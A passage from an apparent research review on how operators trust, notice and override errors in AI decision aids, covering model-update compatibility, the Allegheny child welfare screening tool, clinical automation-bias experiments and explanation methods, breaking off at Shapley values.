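With logistic regression, the researchers could at first raise compatibility on all three tasks with little loss of performance, but raising it further reduced performance more. This may be because a large λ in the formula leaves relatively little weight on the examples that the old model got wrong, where the new model could improve. The researchers also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, but this worked less well because the old model was less accurate and its probabilities were less reliable.

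Compatibility can also conflict with the interests of the people the decisions affect. Suppose the 15 corrected errors in the earlier example were missed cases of sepsis, while the 10 new ones were false alarms. A hospital should probably accept that exchange and warn its staff, but the compatibility score counts only the 10 new errors against the update. If the old errors fell mainly on one group of patients, a developer who avoided disrupting staff habits could leave that group with worse care. The additional penalty makes correcting old errors a lower priority, although it does not reward the model for repeating them.

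Even a fully compatible update can leave operators with an outdated habit. In CAJA, a player who keeps overriding Marvin where it has improved only misses the chance to earn 4 cents. A nurse who has learned to dismiss alerts for one kind of patient may keep dismissing them after they become accurate. When ECMWF removed the false rain from AIFS, a forecaster used to ignoring light rain at the affected points could have ignored real rain there.

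### Do people notice that a model has changed?

CAJA players saw the result of every decision immediately, while real operators may wait months or never find out. With slow feedback, an incompatible update would do harm for longer. Operators would also have learned less about the old model, so an update in the first few weeks may invalidate little knowledge. Real operators also have expertise that the game deliberately excluded. A physician who examines the patient may catch a new error without knowing where the model tends to err.

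Later research has only partly filled these gaps. *Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) observes that researchers have usually treated decision-makers as static, although their mental models change as they work with AI. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few studies have compared patterns of AI errors.

People often don't change their stated beliefs about an AI's accuracy, even when they get immediate feedback. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI help with grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 7,200 trials, participants learned whether the AI had been right and rated its chance of being right in future from 0 to 100. In 67.3% of trials, the rating did not change. Participants who never changed a rating ended a task an average of 29.5 points from the AI's true accuracy,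 compared with 21.1 points for the others, although both groups had started about equally far from it.

A person may have learned something from a case even if their rating did not change. If they believe the AI is right 70% of the time, and hold that belief as firmly as if it were based on ten earlier cases, one more success should raise their estimate only to 8/11, or about 73%. Many people would not bother to move a slider by so little. Biswas and colleagues make the same point about small changes and rounding. Participants also rated the AI's overall accuracy, not where it made errors, and the researchers did not test the effect of updating the AI. Participants were more likely to change a rating when the outcome was far from what they expected, so an error in an area where people trust the AI might at least attract their attention.

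Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, asked people whether an update had improved a software agent that collected coloured balls on a grid. Five times, their 280 participants, recruited online, watched the agent, corrected its moves and received an updated version. The researchers warned them that an update could make the agent worse. Some participants then compared the old and new agents on the grid they had just corrected. When the update had made the agent worse across a standard set of 18 grids, only 42.0% of these participants' choices were correct, below the 50% expected from guessing. Another group compared the agents on a grid chosen to maximise the difference in their scores, and got 72.7% right.

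Participants may have been especially inclined to believe in these updates because the updates were prompted by their own corrections. An operator who receives a new version from a supplier has no such stake in it. The two groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, so asking staff whether an update briefing was helpful would not have shown which demonstration worked better.

Solomon and colleagues needed a rule for scoring each agent's performance to choose the revealing grids. To find such revealing cases, a hospital would need patients' outcomes and both versions' predictions for the same patients. It could collect these by running one version unseen alongside the other, as the four health systems did with the old and new Epic models. Staff could then study the cases where the versions disagreed. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023)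 also proposes describing a system's weak spots to its users, but developers would have to revise those descriptions whenever an update moved the error boundary.

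## How do early mistakes affect operators' trust?

An operator who sees a new system make a mistake may learn something about where it goes wrong, but may also start to doubt its other predictions. Some doubt is sensible early on, when nobody knows how accurate the system is at the operator's site. Doubt becomes a problem if the operator starts ignoring predictions that are mostly right.

### Trust after a visible error

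*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reports three studies in which university students used an automated aid to help them decide whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err.

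In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who makes the same mistake. When choosing between a statistical algorithm and a human forecaster, people were especially reluctant to choose the algorithm after seeing it perform, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

People don't necessarily distrust algorithms from the start. In six experiments, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that members of the public followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. The experiments measured how far people moved from their first estimate towards the advice. Someone who first guesses 60, receives the advice 80 and settles on 70 has moved halfway, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. The two papers' results are compatible, partly because the papers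 measure different things. A person who gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.4 makes considerable use of it, but might still pick their own forecast if they had to choose between the two.

Algorithm aversion leads to worse predictions when the algorithm is more accurate than people, as Dietvorst and colleagues say such algorithms generally are. At a new site, the algorithm may not be more accurate. Suppose a system advertised as 95% accurate makes five errors in its first 20 cases. If it were 95% accurate at that site, the chance of five or more errors would be only about 0.3%, so staff would have good reason to lose confidence in it.

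*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), a later paper by the same researchers, looked for ways to make people more willing to use an imperfect algorithm. In three studies, participants whose pay depended on accuracy chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts. They were more willing to use the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Operators who can override a prediction already have this kind of control, so they may be more willing to use an algorithm than people who must accept or reject it outright, though using it more won't necessarily improve their decisions.

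### When the errors come first

Sanchez's *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* points out that most researchers had studied how often an aid errs and had almost completely ignored when it errs. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) tested the effect of timing with 40 photographs of insects, spiders and similar animals. Each photograph came with a species label, supposedly from an image classifier, and a highlighted area meant to explain the label. An entomologist on the team had actually prepared both, and she made 19 labels correct and 21 wrong.

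Some participants saw all the correct labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. They judged for themselves whether each label was right, and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7 after every five photographs. Of the 111 people in the analysis, 55 had at least a year of university coursework in entomology. The other 56, mostly computing students, knew little or nothing about it.

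Among trained participants, those who saw the wrong labels first reported much lower trust on average. Order made no significant difference to the novices, who trusted the system either way and overestimated its accuracy. Based on the published F statistic (26.14), this interaction between expertise and order accounted for about 20% of the variation in average trust that the other factors left unexplained, which psychologists usually call a large effect. The novices probably kept their trust because they could not recognise the errors, and the same could happen to an operator who never learns how cases turn out.

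The average ratings overstate the effect of a bad start, though. Imagine someone who rates the system purely by the share of labels that have been correct so far:

| Photographs seen | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 76% | 63% | 54% | 48% | 80% |
| Wrong labels first | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% | 30% | 40% | 48% | 17% |

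Even if a person gives early and late errors the same weight, their average rating over the session depends heavily on the order of the errors. Answers from the end of the session are a fairer test, because by then everyone had seen the same 40 labels. In those answers, trained participants who had seen the correct labels first still estimated the system's accuracy significantly higher than those who had seen the wrong ones first. A longer trust questionnaire showed no clear effect of order (p = 0.055). A bad start therefore seems to have some lasting effect, but probably a smaller one than the average ratings suggest.

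### Does lost trust recover?

The 27 trained participants who saw the wrong labels first then saw 19 correct labels in a row. Their trust ratings rose slightly but stayed low. Eight wrote that their trust had increased, five that it had decreased, and 11 that they did not trust the system at all. One noticed the improvement but still distrusted the system because "the misidentifications it made were too scandalous". However, the session lasted only about 20 minutes, and a system that is wrong more than half the time does not deserve much trust, so the result is weak evidence about how a nurse would regard a good system months after a bad first week.

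A simple calculation suggests that even an open-minded operator would regain trust slowly. Suppose an engineer starts with a neutral view, as if she had already seen one true warning and one false one. Three of the new system's first five warnings are false, so, counting the two imagined warnings, she estimates that 3/7, or 43%, of its warnings are true. If 90% of the later warnings are true, she will need about 26 more before her estimate reaches 80%. The gearbox system described earlier produced only 25 warnings in a year across six wind farms.

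An operator has to keep checking the warnings to find out whether they have become more reliable. If she ignores them, her distrust can last long after they have improved.

Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight nurses and nine prescribing clinicians (nearly all physicians) during the early deployment of CONCERN, which shows a green, yellow or red circle for a hospital patient's risk of getting worse. The participants had used it for one to six months. Their trust grew when the colour matched their own impression of the patient and fell when it did not. Some minded disagreement less because they treated the colour as one piece of information among several. The researchers interviewed each person only once, so the study can't show whether anyone lost trust and later regained it. That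 would require measuring the same operators' trust repeatedly over months of real use.

Agreement with a clinician's own opinion is also a poor test of a system. If a clinician and a system are each right in 80% of yes/no cases and their errors are unrelated, they disagree in 32% of cases, and the system is right in half of those. A clinician who lost trust after every disagreement would do so just as often when the system was right as when it was wrong. Agreement is even harder to interpret with CONCERN because it bases its predictions on nurses' records, including how often they measure vital signs and what they write in their notes. A worried nurse may take more measurements, raising the score and making it appear to confirm her worry.

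### Why more trust is not the goal

In their review *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) report that people tend to use automation they trust and reject automation they don't. Raising operators' trust in a system as a whole is therefore likely to make them follow more of its wrong predictions as well as more of its correct ones.

Dzindolet and colleagues found that students who knew why an automated aid might err trusted and relied on it more, even when it did not deserve their trust. An explanation for an error can reassure operators without helping them spot the next one. Suppose a supplier tells a wind farm's engineers that a faulty temperature sensor caused a false warning. The engineers can use this information if they can see which warnings depend on that sensor. Otherwise, they may just become more confident in all the warnings.

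High trust can also mean that operators have not noticed the errors. In Nourani and colleagues' experiment, the novices trusted a system that was wrong on 21 of 40 photographs. A manager who surveyed only the novices might have concluded that the launch was going well.

### What forecasters want before they rely on a new model

Weather forecasters show little sign of a special aversion to machine learning, perhaps because they have long worked with imperfect computer models and usually find out quickly whether a forecast was right. In *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology*, Harrison, McGovern and colleagues (2025) surveyed forecasters and researchers at a 2021 US event for trying out new forecasting tools. They found few differences in how participants judged machine learning products and other products. Forecasters, researchers and academics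 differed notably in what they thought would make a new product succeed, so developers may misjudge what forecasters need.

Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 US National Weather Service forecasters for *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*. Each forecaster looked at one of two experimental tools, one that predicted severe hail and one that predicted the type of thunderstorm. They rated the tool's trustworthiness from 0 to 10 after a short introduction, and again after reading about six of its features. The first ratings ranged from 2 to 8, and three forecasters declined to give one because they had too little information. The final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9, and most were 7 or higher.

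Verification, which compares a tool's past forecasts with what happened, made the tool seem more trustworthy to 14 of the 16 forecasters. A description of the modelling technique did so for 13, and information about the developers did so for 11. These counts are too close to show that forecasters value a track record more than an explanation. The verification results also impressed some of the forecasters, so the interviews don't show how they would have reacted to a poor record.

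A forecaster could rate the tool higher and still not be ready to use it. One raised their rating from 2 to 8 but still wanted "my own personal experience" with it before trusting it further. Another said using a tool once or twice was not enough and that "it's got to be multiple cases".

In a survey before the interviews, at least half of the forecasters said it was essential, both in training and on shift, to know how well a tool verifies and how it fails. They also wanted to be able to compare its output with observations. During training, they were more interested in how the tool worked than they were on shift, when they had little time to study it. At first, one wanted to know what went into a model, but said this mattered less once they trusted it. Another would start using a model as soon as it performed well, without needing to know how it reached its results.

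*National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) combines these 16 interviews with 13 about a tool for predicting coastal fog. The researchers did not tell 12 of the 29 forecasters until the end that the tool used machine learning, although several guessed. None of the 12 said that knowing this lowered their opinion of it. Several cared more about whether a product verified well and helped them than about how developers built it, while others said that machine learning made it especially important to know about the training data. Because the two papers share 16 interviews, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

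Forecasters in Norway gave similar answers. *Forecaster perspectives on model quality and verification at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute* (Remes, Køltzow and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with 50 forecasters in Tromsø, Bergen and Oslo. In Bergen and Oslo, the organisers asked what would make participants trust AI forecasts as much as those from physics-based models. The forecasters wanted AI models to match observations at least as well as the existing models do, including in extreme weather. They also wanted to know what training data the developers had used and whether it included extreme events. They asked to run any new model alongside the existing ones for at least six to 12 months, so they could see it in many kinds of weather.

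Even a year may be too short to reveal some faults. AIFS, for example, underestimates the winds around severe storms, and forecasters can learn this from experience only when such a storm arrives. If a region has such a storm once every two years on average, the chance of at least one is about 39% during a 12-month trial and 22% during a six-month trial. Forecasters also asked for case studies of how the model handles rare and extreme events, and these odds are a good reason for that request.

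Forecasters at the Norwegian workshops also wrote notes on how well the existing models predicted different kinds of weather, and marked how sure they were. About 60% of the notes were negative, and forecasters were generally surer of these than of the positive ones. This may mean they remember failures better than successes. Still, several of the strengths and weaknesses they named matched the findings of formal verification, so they had learned something real about the models from experience. Model developers and verification specialists led the discussions, which may have influenced what people said.

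### Explanations can raise or lower clinicians' trust

The forecasters wanted general information about how a model works. In hospitals, researchers have also tried explaining individual predictions, for instance by highlighting part of an X-ray. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the evidence up to March 2023. Of the 778 articles screened, ten measured the effect of explanations on practising clinicians' trust. Explanations increased trust in five studies, could raise or lower it in two, depending on the explanation, and had no clear effect in the other three. Clear, short and clinically relevant explanations tended to increase trust, while complex or contradictory ones could reduce it.

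The five positive results are weaker evidence than they seem. The largest came from a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, in which those who found AI's results easier to understand were more inclined to trust it. This is a correlation, and physicians who already trusted AI may have been more likely to call its results understandable. In another, 70% of the pathologists surveyed agreed that explanations had increased their trust, but this change was self-reported. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as at least moderate in all ten studies.

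A rise in trust can be harmful. In one of the studies with mixed results, 41 physicians and pharmacists were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. None of the ten studies tried to determine how much trust would have been appropriate.

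## Do operators notice and override wrong predictions?

Two studies looked directly at what operators do when a particular prediction is wrong, which trust ratings don't show, and their findings differed. In one, child welfare staff in Pennsylvania often made sensible decisions despite wrong scores from a data fault that lasted months. In the other, the heart-sound experiment described earlier, many physicians followed an AI that was failing badly.

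Both studies concern automation bias, the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own search for evidence. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error it causes. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, the operator acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it. In child welfare, an omission error can leave a child in danger, while a commission error can put a family through an unnecessary investigation.

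### The Allegheny risk score

Allegheny County runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call screeners decide which reports the county should investigate, using what the caller says and hundreds of items in county records, such as criminal history and past contact with child welfare services. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses those records into a score from 1 to 20.

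The score comes from two models. One predicts whether the county will place a child outside the home, and the other predicts whether someone will report the child again. The tool ranks each prediction from 1 to 20, with 20 for the riskiest 5% of cases, and displays the highest rank from either model for any child on the call. If one sibling scores 6 for placement and 12 for a new report, and the other scores 9 and 8, the screener sees a 12. A placement score of 18 or more for any child makes the case a "mandatory screen-in", though a screener can still decide against an investigation with a supervisor's approval.

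After the launch, a fault in the database queries fed the models zeros in place of some of the real values. A family with a long history in the records could therefore look like a family with none. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those screeners saw in the tool's first 17 months, up to December 2017. They left out reports the county had to investigate by law and reports about families already under investigation, because screeners had no choice in those cases.

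### What screeners did with the wrong scores

Screeners did pay attention to the tool. They sent about 45% of cases for investigation both before and after the launch, but they chose different cases. Of the cases that qualified as mandatory on the recalculated score, the share they sent for investigation rose from 58% to 71%.

Screeners also went against the tool more often when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of all cases that the tool flagged as mandatory, but only 57% of those it flagged wrongly. The difference was larger where the fault had made a score too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Caseworkers who visited families in this range opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest. This suggests that many of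 the investigations were justified and that screeners avoided a good number of omission errors.

Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. Except in the highest range, they were about as likely to investigate a case with an inflated score as one with a correct score. This may be because a disturbing call gives a screener a clear reason to doubt a low score, while an unremarkable call gives less reason to doubt a moderately high one. By contrast, Maryland judges in a study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite tended to discount sentencing recommendations that human error had made too harsh, but were more likely to go along with mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

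Most overrides of the mandatory flag probably had nothing to do with the fault. Screeners overrode 34 of every 100 flags, including 43% of the wrong ones. If 20 of every 100 flags were wrong, about nine of the 34 overrides would have corrected a wrong flag and the other 25 would have rejected a correct one. Those 25 were not necessarily mistakes, because the score measures only some kinds of risk, and a screener might also have known that the county had recently investigated the family.

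### Did screeners detect the errors?

The fault lasted many months, but most displayed scores were equal or very close to the recalculated ones, so the study contains far fewer serious errors than the fault's duration might suggest.

The recalculated score is also only an estimate of a child's risk. It comes from the same models run on better data, some of which may have arrived after the call. For example, the person recorded as the perpetrator can change as a case develops. If an investigation led to a change that raised the recalculated score, the screener would seem to have spotted a risk that the tool had missed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than the false zeros did, but the changes could still have made screeners look more perceptive than they were.

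Screeners in the study investigated cases that should have been flagged as mandatory at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. This is one of the study's most encouraging results, but it is hard to explain. Investigations of such cases had risen sharply in the month the tool was launched, and the researchers attribute that rise to the tool. If the flag caused the rise, one would expect screeners to have investigated fewer of the cases that lost their flag because of the fault.

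Alternatively, screeners may have ignored some scores without noticing that they were wrong. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. If Allegheny's screeners did the same, a displayed score of 11 to 15 would have had little influence on them, and they would have investigated the serious cases in that range because of what they heard on the call and read in the records. Those investigations would not show that screeners can recognise a wrong score.

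The screeners do not seem to have identified the fault. Staff can evidently override many wrong predictions, one at a time, without realising that the system is broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners might have found the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, but that they might also have trusted the display and stopped looking at the original records.

### Later research on the same tool

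In a later study, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared the accuracy of screeners using the tool with that of the tool alone. They had first calculated that the tool alone would have been accurate for 51.0% of children, compared with 46.5% for screeners using it. After the county sent them new data and advised them to exclude different cases, they calculated 48.4% for the tool alone and 50.4% for screeners using it. The researchers no longer think their data show which is more accurate.

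Even with perfect records, it would be hard to tell whether screeners override wrong predictions, because a decision to investigate can lead to a child being placed in care and so help make the prediction come true. Screeners were also not trying to predict the same things as the tool. One objected to its use of old records, saying that a prison term from ten years earlier "has nothing to do with what's going on today", according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022).

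In both analyses, screeners' overrides narrowed a racial gap. In the second, the tool alone would have sent 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children for investigation, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Screeners using the tool sent 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. The overrides therefore followed a pattern, but the narrower gap does not show that each one was correct.

Screeners did all this knowing little about the tool. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports that the county gave them minimal information about how it worked. They considered the tool unreliable because it behaved in unexpected ways, and they made a collaborative "game" out of learning more about it. These findings come from interviews and observations by Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), which the 2023 paper summarises.

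### Physicians and a failing AI

The heart-sound experiment exposed people to a much more severe fault. Schlicker and colleagues told their 48 participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. The AI was then right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Participants made the final decision on each sound and could replay it as often as they liked.

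Participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so they followed 42% of them. Anyone who had worked this out could have scored 100% by reversing every recommendation. Only six people (12.5%) reported the system's decline without prompting, and 18 (37.5%) did so when the researchers asked about changes in the system.

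Anyone who compared the AI's answers with their own should have been able to see the decline. A physician who is right on 75% of sounds unaided, and whose errors are unrelated to the AI's, would disagree with it on about three of the first ten sounds and seven or eight of the last ten. But she could not tell from a disagreement alone who was wrong. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants' average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03, and their confidence in their own classifications fell almost as much, from 3.39 to 3.04.

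Half the participants had to classify each sound before seeing the recommendation, a form of cognitive forcing meant to make people think for themselves. The accuracy of these first answers did not fall significantly over the four blocks, but participants became less confident in them. In the last block, this group averaged 52% accuracy after seeing the recommendations, so some of them must have abandoned correct answers. The group that saw the recommendation first averaged 65%. Individual scores varied widely, and a simple t-test on the two averages gives a p-value of about 0.09, so the result is better evidence that judging first did not help than that it did harm.

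Participants also overrode some of the AI's correct recommendations. In the first block, they averaged 1.86 errors, while the AI made one. The AI's mistake can account for at most one of theirs, so they must have overridden at least 9.5% of its correct recommendations.

Only 11 participants were experienced doctors; 37.5% of the sample were final-year medical students and 40% were resident physicians. Everyone also completed the blocks in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the decline, although the steady accuracy of the first answers makes it less likely to be the main cause. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra sign that something was wrong, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

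### Wrong advice on X-rays, mammograms and written cases

Earlier research had found that physicians often follow wrong advice. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight chest X-rays. Each case came with advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some participants thought it came from an AI and others from an experienced radiologist.

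Both groups made significantly more mistakes when the advice was wrong, whoever they thought had given it. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they were told it came from an AI, but this did not affect their diagnostic accuracy, so their ratings were a poor guide to how they used the advice.

Gaube and colleagues also found that 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians, whom they called susceptible, gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong. But each person received only two pieces of wrong advice. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of resisting each one, 25% would fail both times, 25% would succeed both times and 50% would do one of each. The actual figures were close to this, at 28%, 28% and 44%. Two cases are therefore too few for a hospital to identify which of its staff are too trusting.

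In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 19.8% for inexperienced readers, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones. A system with serious faults could easily produce a similar run of correct results early in its deployment.

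Training people to use AI does not seem to solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan, led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, with 44 physicians. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

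Physicians who received the erroneous recommendations averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the difference on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the recommendations may have been larger.

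Qazi and colleagues also scored the physicians' first-choice diagnoses. Scores averaged 76.1% with the erroneous recommendations and 90.5% with error-free ones. According to the trial's registration on MedPath, a reasonable alternative earned half marks, so these averages are not the percentages of diagnoses that were correct.

Neither this trial nor the X-ray experiment included a group that worked without advice, so the harm from wrong advice is hard to measure. For example, if physicians scored 80% unaided, 85% with correct advice and 73% with wrong advice, only seven points of the 12-point gap between correct and wrong advice would be harm. The other five would be the benefit of correct advice. The heart-sound experiment did have an unaided baseline, and accuracy fell below it once the AI began to fail. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education,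 cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that had the same result.

### Were the call screeners better at catching errors?

The studies' conclusions differ more than their results. This table compares how often people departed from a wrong output or gave the right answer despite it. The X-ray figures are calculated from the shares of physicians who resisted both, one or neither of the two pieces of wrong advice they received.

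| Source | Operators and task | Wrong outputs resisted |
|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Call screeners, wrongly flagged cases | 43% |
| Schlicker and colleagues | Physicians and students, last block of heart sounds | 58% |
| Gaube and colleagues | Radiologists, chest X-rays | about 50% |
| Gaube and colleagues | Other physicians, chest X-rays | about 38% |
| *Augmentation or erosion?* | Radiologists, mammograms | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |

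By this measure, the call screeners did worse than the participants in the heart-sound experiment. The comparison is rough, because a family may need an investigation even if the flag is wrong, and someone guessing in the heart-sound experiment would be right half the time. Still, it suggests that the screeners were not unusually good at overriding wrong outputs. Their clearest success was with scores that were too low, where the tool was not recommending any particular action.

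Several differences between the two jobs could help explain that success. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied past decisions, so they could not vary any of these differences, and their explanations are informed guesses.

**Independent evidence** is probably the most important difference. When the tool read a family's history as zero, the screener could still find the correct history in the records and draw on the call. The physicians had only a recording, its picture and a few details about the patient. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. The X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues hints at this, since wrong advice was particularly damaging when the problem lay in a part of the image that doctors often overlook. But neither of the two main studies varied how much evidence operators had, so its effect there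 remains a conjecture.

**Prior skill.** Researchers can't assign skill at random, so they compare people who already differ in it. Radiologists resisted wrong advice on X-rays more often than other physicians did, and very experienced readers of mammograms did better than beginners. Experience made no difference in the heart-sound experiment, but 11 experienced doctors are too few to rule out an effect.

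De-Arteaga and colleagues say that Allegheny's screeners had all learned to read the records before the tool existed, and ask whether people hired later would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) examined whether experience affected how well screeners compensated for the fault. It found that senior screeners consistently investigated more cases, which complicates any comparison by experience, because someone who investigates more cases will catch more of the scores that are too low even without being better at recognising them.

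De-Arteaga and colleagues think having time to inspect the records helped screeners, and they cite other studies in which time pressure may have increased overreliance. Neither main study varied the time available. The heart-sound participants could replay each recording as often as they liked and still followed many wrong recommendations, so extra time is unlikely to be enough if operators have nothing new to examine.

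**Stated accuracy.** A high accuracy figure can make it reasonable to follow a failing system. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time and believes the AI is right 96% of the time, as the researchers had told participants. If their errors are unrelated, only the AI will be right in 0.96 × 0.25 = 24% of cases, and only the physician in 0.04 × 0.75 = 3%. When they disagree, the physician should expect the AI to be right 24 times out of 27, or 89% of the time. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the figure led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI, but the study could not test this because every participant saw the same figure.

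A later trial came closer to testing whether showing physicians an AI's accuracy helps them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that physicians scored 7.6 points higher when they saw both ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of each recommendation. Because they saw both, the trial can't show whether the accuracy figure helped.

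De-Arteaga and colleagues credit screeners' freedom to contradict the tool. That freedom may be necessary, but participants in the heart-sound study could override the AI without permission and often failed to do so. Allegheny's approval rule applied to every mandatory case from the first day, so the study there can't show how many more wrong flags screeners would have overridden without the rule.

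The county has since added a rule for low scores, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a report by its Department of Human Services. When the score is 12 or below and every child is at least seven years old, the software now selects "screen out" by default, a recommendation not to investigate. Low scores used to leave the decision open. Supervisors can change the default and regularly do, but it applies to some of the scores that screeners had been good at correcting.

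## Do explanations of a prediction help operators catch its errors?

An explanation shows what produced a prediction, such as which inputs raised a risk score most. Allegheny's risk tool showed call screeners a score but not the inputs behind it. In several experiments, explanations did more to help people accept correct predictions than to help them catch wrong ones, although developers hope that operators who see a bad reason will override the prediction.

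### What each kind of explanation can reveal

| Kind | What the operator sees | Error it could reveal | Error it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How much each input raised or lowered the score | A warning that depends on a faulty sensor | A relevant fact that is not among the inputs |
| Image heatmap | The parts of an image that most affected the score | A lung diagnosis that depends on the bones | A wrong judgement about the right spot |
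| Similar past cases | Earlier cases that resemble this one | A warning whose closest matches were all harmless | A new kind of fault |
| Counterfactual | A change that would have altered the prediction | A prediction that depends on a trivial difference | A fault in an input that the counterfactual leaves out |
| Written rationale | An argument for the prediction in ordinary language | A false statement or a gap in the argument | An influence that the argument does not mention |

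*XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators* (Dix, Koltermann et al.) describes a dashboard for a German coal-fired power plant that combines four of these kinds of explanation. A neural network learns to reproduce sensor readings from normal operation. When the plant behaves abnormally, the network's output differs from the real readings, and the dashboard reports an anomaly. The size of the difference for each sensor serves as a feature attribution. The network's output serves as a rough counterfactual, because it approximates what the sensors would have shown in normal operation. The software also looks for past anomalies with a similar pattern of differences. If a clogged coal mill caused the earlier anomaly, the operator might check the mill first. A template turns the numbers into a short written summary.

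These explanations all depend on the same network, so they can all be wrong at the same time. If the network has learned normal operation incorrectly, the attribution, the counterfactual and the similar cases could all support a false alarm.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes one way to make a heatmap. Software blacks out a 20-by-20-pixel square, records how much the model's score changes, and repeats this across the whole image. The squares that change the score most when blacked out appear brightest. The map shows which parts of the image affected the score, but not why they affected it.

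Counterfactuals and rationales can mislead by leaving out factors that affect the prediction. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) imagine a bank that tells a rejected applicant she would have been approved with a higher income, a longer time in her job and a smaller loan. The bank does not mention that the model would also have approved her if she were a man. They also give an example of an unfaithful explanation, which cites stable employment even though the model does not use it.

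The kind of explanation does not always matter much. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports an experiment in which 121 participants received AI advice with performance figures, feature contributions or similar examples. Each group detected, on average, between 60% and 62% of the infections.

### Shapley values for a failing pump

A common way to calculate feature attributions comes from game theory. Imagine telling the model its inputs one at a time and noting how much the predicted risk changes at each step. The size of each change depends on the order, so the method averages over every possible order. The result for input *i* is its Shapley value:

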